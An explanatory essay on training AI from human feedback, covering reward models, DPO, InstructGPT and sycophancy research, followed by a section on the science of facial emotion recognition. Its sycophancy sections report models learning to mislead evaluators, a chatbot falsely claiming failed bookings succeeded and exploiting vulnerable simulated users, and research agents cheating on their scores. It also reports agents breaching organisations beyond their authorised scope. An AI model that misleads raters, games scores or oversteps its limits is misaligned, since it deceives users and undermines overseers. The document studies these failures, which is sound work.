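People find it hard to give consistent scores. A rater who gives one answer 7 out of 10 in the morning may give a similar one 5 in the afternoon, but she can usually say which of the two she prefers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people for comparisons for this reason, and used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, to turn them into rewards. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, then

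P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability p that people prefer A to B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 in A's favour gives 73 per cent. If we know p from people's choices, we can calculate the difference as ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 90 per cent preference for A implies a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

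Adding 100 to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a reward shows only how an output compares with others, not whether it is good. The difference between two rewards reflects how consistently people choose one output over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If nine raters in ten prefer answer A for its tidier layout, its reward is 2.2 higher than answer B's. If B instead recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, but only half of the raters notice and the rest prefer B's style, the two rewards are equal.

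Because people can't compare every output that training produces, developers train a reward model to predict their choices. It is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to minimise

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

averaged over all the comparisons. If the reward model already puts the chosen answer ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the rejected answer ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the training procedure makes a larger correction. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time, since raters sometimes slip even when one option is obviously better.

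### Training on the scores

In the reinforcement-learning step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is most reliable on answers like those that people compared. If training goes on long enough, the language model may drift towards unusual text that scores well for no good reason. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise, on average, is

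r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes y, π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability, and β sets the price of drifting. If an answer has become eight times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.1. With β at 0.5, the penalty takes about one point off its score.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that would maximise this quantity exactly:

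π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives only two answers to a question, A and B, equally often, and 73 per cent of raters prefer A, so that A leads by 1. With β at 1, the best policy gives A 73 per cent of the time, which matches the raters' split. With β at 0.5 it gives A 88 per cent of the time, and with β at 0.1 more than 99.9 per cent. A weak penalty can therefore turn a moderate majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour, and people who share the minority's preference will almost never get the answer they want.

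*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, removes the need for a separate reward model, which is hard to train well and can spoil the policy if it is poor (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). DPO rearranges the formula above to express the reward in terms of the policy, r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x), and puts this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The Z(x) term cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt, so the result depends only on how much more or less likely each answer has become since the start of training. Developers can therefore adjust the language model directly until these changes predict the raters' choices, without reinforcement learning. The original paper reports results as good as or better than those of the older methods, but leaves open how well the trained model handles unfamiliar prompts.

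### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. They gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. The system matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because its short clips were confusing.

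The researchers also gave feedback themselves to teach behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. A second robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in a racing game learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. It would be hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

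Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to OpenAI's GPT-3, which could continue a text fluently but often failed to do what users asked. They hired about 40 contractors to help train a new model, InstructGPT. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts (ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons), and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, they trained the language model by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of further human labels.

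Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on tests of social bias, and it got worse at some standard language tests until the researchers mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training.

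Ouyang and colleagues say this process aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in general. The contractors agreed with each other on only about 73 per cent of comparisons. But their preferences were not purely personal. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices 72.4 per cent of the time and the remaining contractors' choices 69.6 per cent of the time.

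The researchers' own expectations of how the model should behave also shifted. They put helpfulness to the user first during training but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, and a single reward had to represent both sets of priorities.

### Who gives the feedback now

OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT in much the same way. Developers have since replaced many human comparisons with judgements by other AI models and with automatic checks.

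Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the first approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They gave a language model a list of written principles and had it criticise and revise its own answers. A model then used the principles to compare pairs of answers for harm, while people still made the comparisons for helpfulness, and both sets of comparisons helped train the reward model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models and said that Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers.

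Automatic checks suit tasks with answers that a program can verify, such as maths problems with known solutions or code that can be tested. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards of this kind to train a model called R1-Zero, without first showing it human examples of reasoning. The model's success rate on a mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, because the main reward depended on the answer. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and used reward models to judge helpfulness and harm.

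Developers don't publish enough to show what share of their training signal comes directly from people. People still write the principles, choose the tasks and tests, and supply example answers. They also compare outputs where no program can check the result, such as for tone or personal advice. Much of their judgement has therefore moved from individual answers to the rules and tests that produce the scores. This lets a small group influence far more training than it could by rating answers, but people may never check most of the scores. For example, if hospital staff write the rule "be considerate to patients", an AI judge has to score whether a rattling trolley breaks it, and that score may differ from the one nurses would give.

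### Situations the raters never saw

The experiments using people's comparisons give good evidence that feedback moves a machine's behaviour towards what raters prefer. But the same choices can fit several different rewards, so these results don't mean that anyone can predict the machine's behaviour in new situations.

Suppose nurses compare daytime clips of the hospital robot and always choose the route that is both shorter and quieter. A reward model that gives higher scores to shorter routes predicts their choices perfectly, and so does one that gives higher scores to quieter routes. At night the shorter route passes sleeping patients, and only the model that favours quiet would steer the robot away from it. Neither the robot's daytime behaviour nor tests on more daytime clips would show the nurses which of the two it has learned.

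Training can also lead the policy into situations that the raters never judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. This happened because the reward model had captured only part of the aim. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduced the problem, much as DAgger collects corrections for the learner's own mistakes. But once a system is in use, people keep bringing it new situations, usually with no rater to judge them. A policy may also learn to produce outputs that score highly although raters would reject them, or to flatter raters who reward flattery.

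Feedback sometimes carries over well to tasks unlike most of the training data. More than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. The researchers had to test the model to learn this, because they could not have predicted it from the contractors' rankings. Newer models still surprise people. In the dilemma from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave a reason for driving straight on, but it swerved once they swapped the men and the women. A rater who approved of the stated reason would not have expected that.

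After rating a hundred deliveries, the nurse knows which ones she approved of, but not what the robot has learned from her ratings. She may reasonably assume that the robot has learned her reasons, and so predict what it will do at night from what she thinks it should do.

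## When does feedback teach a machine to please people instead?

Suppose a hospital uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from staff to train a chatbot that answers their questions. A nurse wants correct answers, but her thumbs-up means only that an answer looked correct when she read it. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers that raters approve of, which may not be the ones they would choose if they knew all the facts. This can produce sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

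### Why a confident guess can beat an honest answer

Suppose staff ask about rare drugs, and the chatbot's best guess is right only 40 per cent of the time. If it admits that it doesn't know, raters approve half the time. If it guesses confidently, they approve of every right guess, and also of 40 per cent of the wrong ones because they miss the mistake. Let q be the share of guesses that are right and u the share of wrong guesses that pass unnoticed. The approval rate for guessing is then

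q + (1 − q) × u = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64

Raters approve of the chatbot's guesses 64 per cent of the time, but approve only 50 per cent of the time when it honestly says that it doesn't know, so training teaches it to guess. If raters spotted every mistake, they would approve of only 40 per cent of the guesses, and the same training would teach the chatbot to say that it doesn't know.

This can happen even when raters aren't especially careless. With these numbers, guessing is the better strategy as long as they approve more than one in six wrong guesses. Adding raters helps less than one might hope. If five people judge each answer and each independently misses 40 per cent of the mistakes, a majority still approves 32 per cent of the wrong guesses, and guessing earns approval 59 per cent of the time. If all five lack the same piece of knowledge, they will miss the same mistakes, and a majority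 vote will catch no more of them than a single rater would.

Once the chatbot has learned to guess, it could raise its approval from 64 to 76 per cent by getting 60 per cent of its guesses right instead of 40 per cent. It could reach the same approval without getting more guesses right if it worded its mistakes so convincingly that 60 per cent of them passed unnoticed. Learning to do this may be easier than learning pharmacology.

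### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said she liked it. They often gave up correct answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Even a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27 per cent.

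To find out whether raters encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

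A reward model can learn the same tendency. Sharma and colleagues wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually beat the persuasive answer, but lost to it 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Their errors came from being unable to tell which answer was right rather than from vanity, since they were judging somebody else's belief.

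Later work suggests that raters are less to blame for teaching machines to please people than they had seemed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human comparisons. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest preferences for validation often appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

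### Sycophancy before anyone gives a rating

If raters reward undeserved agreement only some of the time, sycophancy may also have other sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have copies available from each stage of training. Like InstructGPT, each model starts as a base model that only predicts text, then learns from example answers and then from preferences.

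The researchers gave every copy three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user pushes back. The second measures how often it agrees with the user's stated opinions on politics, philosophy or language technology. The third measures flattery in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives the average percentage of sycophantic responses across the three families.

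| Test | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Flatters the user in advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase from preference training onwards came in OLMo 3's last stage of training, which uses rewards that a program can verify. Its score for siding with users' opinions rose from 82 to 94 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data probably matters more than raters' preferences.

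These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for large commercial models. The example answers may also have already contained sycophancy. OpenAI, for instance, uses example answers from people or existing models, and a model that has already learned to please raters could pass on its sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. They argued that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, but it remained. Preference training can therefore be at fault for failing to remove sycophancy, even when it didn't create it.

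### Mistakes that raters cannot see

A rater who dislikes flattery may still approve a wrong answer because she has no time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to exploit this during training. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. In a pilot study, people had judged programs mostly by running a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

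They then hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories, allowing three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. For stories, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In the earlier example's terms, u rose while q barely changed.

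In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results. The reward models scored answers about a story without seeing the story. The model being trained saw only a short extract, which lacked the information needed to answer about 87 per cent of the questions. It therefore had little chance of earning reward with correct answers and could improve mainly by sounding convincing. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

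The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original effect also disappeared when they changed the model but kept the short extracts, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. They accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary practice. Their repaired version suggests that models learn to give correct answers when the reward can detect correctness. The nurse who rates an answer about a drug she has never heard of is closer to the faulty version, because she also lacks the information needed to check the answer.

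### Feedback from users

Developers can also train a chatbot on its users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small Llama model and simulated users whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down came from another language model. In one setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the tool, so the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage harmful wishes.

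Most people would not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users doing so. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details about their character and still behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. No real people took part, and the researchers designed the vulnerable users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. It does show that a chatbot can behave well on average while treating a few users badly.

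Real users' ratings played a part in the best-known case. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the causes.

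Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. In an earlier post, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

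Short-term feedback is a poor guide to advice because people like being told that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that every one of these writers did, but the models told them, on average, that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the forum's verdicts reflect mainly American norms, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few eccentric verdicts.

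Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Half talked to a version that the researchers had made sycophantic, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. On a scale from 1 to 7, this group felt about one point more in the right than the other group and was half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and find that the eleven models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made no difference, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

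The experiments measured intentions straight after a conversation, so nobody knows how many of these people later apologised. Even so, a developer who used their ratings as a training reward would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot.

### When raters want different things

Even well-informed raters may disagree. Suppose the hospital robot meets a nurse in a narrow corridor. Half the nurses want it to stop and wait, and half want it to keep going so that they can step aside. Each nurse gives her favourite behaviour 10 points, the opposite 0, and creeping forward 6. Stopping and keeping going both average 5, so the robot learns to creep. That was no nurse's first choice, and a nurse who assumes the robot has learned hers will predict its movements wrongly.

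Asking the nurses for comparisons instead of scores doesn't solve the problem. Half of them prefer stopping to creeping, half prefer the reverse, and the other pairs split evenly too. The formula that turns choices into rewards then gives all three behaviours the same reward. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the robot behaves as it did before training, even though every nurse had a clear preference.

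People who judge a machine's output often disagree, as InstructGPT's contractors did. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, each program was either right or wrong, yet two people's verdicts on the same program had a correlation of only 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement. More time would probably reduce that kind of disagreement, but it won't reconcile people who want different things from a machine. OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

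Developers can respond by letting a system adapt to each user. The robot could stop for one nurse and keep going for another, so that both get what they expect. But a system that learns what each person approves of can also learn which people it can fool, as happened with the simulated users. Williams and colleagues point out that this personalisation can look the same as a hidden fault that only certain users trigger.

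### What the remedies have fixed

AI assistance can help raters find mistakes they would otherwise miss. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers about a story that the human judge could not read in full. Judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that a model trained to criticise code found more bugs than paid reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist. Wen and colleagues complained that researchers had seldom tried such methods on subtle, misleading errors. In the rare-drugs example, assistance would have to cut the share of unnoticed mistakes from 40 per cent to below 17 per cent. It would not help with users who enjoy praise they know is undeserved.

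Written principles define a good answer for a model or whoever judges it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update went out. The document could not prevent the launch because nobody was testing whether the model followed it. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

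Principles have more effect when they influence the score. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model judged. When the model picked the best of up to 32 answers this way, its choices were consistently less sycophantic than those it made without the request. Williams and colleagues had less success using language models to remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version with a list of written principles. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Mixing in ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests, which could lead a developer to think the problem was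 mostly fixed.

A better-chosen reward changes which behaviour scores highest. Suppose the hospital chatbot earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for admitting that it doesn't know, and −1 for a wrong answer. Guessing about rare drugs now earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so the chatbot does better to admit that it doesn't know. Guessing scores higher only when the chatbot is more likely to be right than wrong. This approach requires researchers to know the correct answers, but it works when they do. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, their models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. However, a reward for correct answers doesn't teach a model how to treat a user's opinions, and OLMo 3 sided with users more often after this kind of training.

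### Handing the search to automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for better training methods. They chose ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, which they defined as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and tested it on three to five benchmarks.

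A method's score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which for two benchmarks is the square root of their product, so they couldn't succeed by fixing only one symptom. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and none on the other would score zero overall, while one that closed 40 per cent on both would score 0.4. Methods the agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to others.

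For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures where experienced researchers had supplied ideas, the agents' best methods beat the best human ones. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and no chance to test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Monitors also caught agents cheating on their scores in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, or by concealing a step that broke the rules.

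Agents overstepped their limits more seriously elsewhere in 2026. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In August OpenAI published a technical report on an attack that its own agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Acting without authorisation is different from sycophancy, and human ratings may have had nothing to do with these failures, so fixing sycophancy would not necessarily prevent them.

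The study of automated researchers covers failures that a benchmark can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are hard to supervise, agents may produce research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Much sycophancy is easy enough to supervise, because a test can show whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. It is harder to judge whether someone should apologise after a quarrel, particularly when the chatbot has heard only one side.

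## Can machines read human emotion well enough to act on it?

Ratings show a developer only what people choose to report. A nurse who finds a chatbot's answer useless may close the window without rating it, and even a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the answer confused her or made her angry. Emotion recognition is meant to supply this missing information, which developers might use to help her or, as implicit feedback, to train the system. But a camera can only record that her eyebrows went up, so the system has to infer what she feels, and psychologists disagree about how far anyone can do that from a face.

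### From sensor to label

Programs that analyse faces generally work in three steps (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020, *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*). The program finds the face in the picture, tracks landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, and classifies the pattern they form. Suppose the hospital robot films the nurse for four seconds at 25 frames a second. In a typical frame, the classifier might give surprise a score of 0.7, fear 0.2 and every other emotion close to zero. The emotion with the highest total score over all 100 frames becomes the label for the clip, in this case surprise.

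Other signals need other measurements, which engineers call features. Voice software measures pitch, loudness and speed. Wearable sensors record heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. For text, a language model usually turns the words into numbers that a classifier can use. Engineers chose the features by hand in older systems, whereas neural networks learn their own from raw recordings. A multimodal system combines several signals, either by feeding them all into one model or merging the predictions of separate models.

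An emotion recognition system may output a category or a position on a scale. All eight commercial products that Dupré and colleagues tested sort faces into anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Other systems estimate how pleasant a feeling is and how aroused the person is, often on scales from −1 to 1. A mildly irritated nurse might get −0.3 for pleasantness and 0.2 for arousal, and a furious one −0.8 and 0.8. Scales can represent weak or mixed feelings that fit no single category. But a terrified nurse might also get −0.8 and 0.8, and the robot should respond differently to terror and fury.

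### What the labels record

A classifier learns to match recordings to labels, so it can only be as good as the labels. No instrument measures anger directly. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on faces, reports that no known pattern in the body or brain reliably identifies an emotion. Skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and it also rises during other emotions. Some studies find a distinctive bodily pattern for anger, but later studies with the same methods find different ones.

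Researchers therefore rely on somebody's judgement to label emotions, as in the two video collections that Dupré and colleagues used. For one, a psychologist told 78 people to portray each of the six emotions in turn, so the label "anger" means that the person was told to portray anger. For the other, students watched ten minutes of film and television scenes chosen to provoke emotions. The collection's makers then picked out moments and assigned each to an emotion, so "anger" means that a student looked angry to them. Neither label shows what the person felt, so a classifier that matched every label in both collections would have learned to predict the psychologist's instructions and the makers' judgements.

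Asking people how they feel gets closer, although they may not notice a feeling or have a word for it. It also interrupts them.

Posed faces are a poor substitute for real ones because people pose what they believe an emotion looks like. Barrett and colleagues compare studies of both kinds and find that posed faces match textbook expressions more closely than the faces people make during emotional events. Skilled actors are less predictable. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. The actors' faces were moderately consistent and distinctive only for fear, happiness and surprise. Observers also judged the same face differently after reading the scenario.

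### The dispute over faces

The six categories come largely from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that people everywhere make and recognise the same expressions for a small set of basic emotions. In 1978 he and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, or FACS, which divides expressions into numbered movements called action units. Trained coders use it to describe a face without naming an emotion. A separate set of hypotheses links combinations of movements to emotions, as in these three examples from Barrett and colleagues.

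| Emotion | Proposed movements (action units) |
|---|---|
| Anger | Brows lowered (4), upper eyelids raised (5), eyelids tightened (7), lips tightened (23) |
| Happiness | Cheeks raised (6), corners of the lips pulled up (12) |
| Surprise | Inner and outer brows raised (1 and 2), upper eyelids raised (5), jaw dropped (26) |

Basic-emotion researchers think anger has a typical facial expression that varies somewhat. They attribute larger departures to social rules or to people's efforts to hide what they feel. They also hold that the typical expression can identify the emotion, and emotion classifiers depend on that assumption.

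Ekman's best-known evidence comes from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who at the time had little contact with the West. He read short stories to some of them and asked them to show how their faces would look in each situation. Thirty-four American students then watched videos of nine of these people and chose one of six emotion words for each expression. They picked the intended word 73 per cent of the time for happiness, 68 for sadness, 51 for anger and 46 for disgust, but only 27 for surprise and 18 for fear. Guessing would have been right about 17 per cent of the time. The Fore and the students evidently shared some beliefs about expressions. But the expressions were posed, and Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in remote societies during emotional events. When other researchers showed Ekman's photographs of the Fore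 to Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, the islanders did not label them as he had.

Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry, and smile when happy, more often than would happen by chance. But they argue that people often feel an emotion without making its supposed expression, or make the expression without feeling the emotion, and that researchers have tested too few cultures and situations. In one analysis they cite, which pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants, the predicted expression appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent for individual emotions.

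People also use facial expressions for purposes other than showing emotion. In a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight smiled with raised cheeks, which supposedly shows real happiness, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time. Raised eyebrows, which the hospital robot would classify as surprise, are a greeting between friends in Europe and the United States and can mean "yes" in Samoa.

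In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled the evidence again. The average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted expression was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they counted partial ones. The correlation between the strength of a feeling and the strength of its expression averaged 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. The link was weakest overall for surprise, the emotion the robot is supposed to detect.

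Basic-emotion researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also argue that the analysis left out relevant studies, including some on amusement, that would have strengthened the result.

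Much of this disagreement is about what "reliably" means. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and facial expressions are connected, which is what a theory of emotion requires. But at that correlation, the strength of the feeling accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the strength of the expression. A product that labels one nurse's feeling from a single facial expression needs a much closer connection, which Witkower and colleagues do not show.

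Some researchers who support the basic-emotion view have moved towards richer measurements. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* describes a commentary by Tracy and three co-authors on the 2019 review. They wrote that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even if they don't match six emotions one to one, and they proposed measuring the voice, head and body as well. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, which treats emotions as products of evolution, lists jealousy, envy and regret among the emotions that seem to have no distinctive facial expression.

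A third position is that separate parts of an expression come from separate judgements about a situation, which psychologists call appraisals. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes theories of this kind. If they are right, the nurse's eyebrows might show that she finds the detour unexpected, without showing whether she is annoyed, curious or frightened. That could be enough for a robot that only has to decide whether to explain itself.

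### Why most scowls could be false alarms

Even a machine that detects every scowl perfectly may be wrong about anger most of the time. Barrett wrote in Scientific American that angry people in urban cultures scowl, or make some of the movements of a scowl, about 35 per cent of the time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 per cent of people who aren't angry also scowl, perhaps because they are concentrating, and that 5 per cent of hospital staff are angry at any moment. In a group of 2,000 staff, the numbers would be:

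| | Scowling | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Angry** | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| **Not angry** | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| **Total** | 225 | 1,775 | 2,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 people who scowl are angry, or about 16 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(angry | scowl) = (0.35 × 0.05) / (0.35 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

The machine would also miss 65 of the 100 angry people. Its overall accuracy would be 87 per cent (1,745 of 2,000 people), which looks respectable but is lower than the 95 per cent a program would achieve by never calling anyone angry.

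The 35 per cent is uncertain. In the 2019 press release, Barrett put the share of angry people who scowl at about 25 per cent, which would lower the answer from 16 to 12 per cent.

The other two numbers, the share of people who are angry and how often people scowl when they aren't, matter more. If the robot has just blocked the fire door and half the people nearby are angry about it, a scowl means anger 78 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent of people who aren't angry scowl, the chance that a scowl means anger in the original example rises to 65 per cent. Barrett and colleagues report that most studies don't record how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion, so nobody can say with confidence which figure is realistic. Scowls may still be useful evidence of anger, but a company can't know how useful its scowl detector is until it has measured how often people scowl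 for other reasons in the place where it will use the detector.

### Commercial systems on unposed faces

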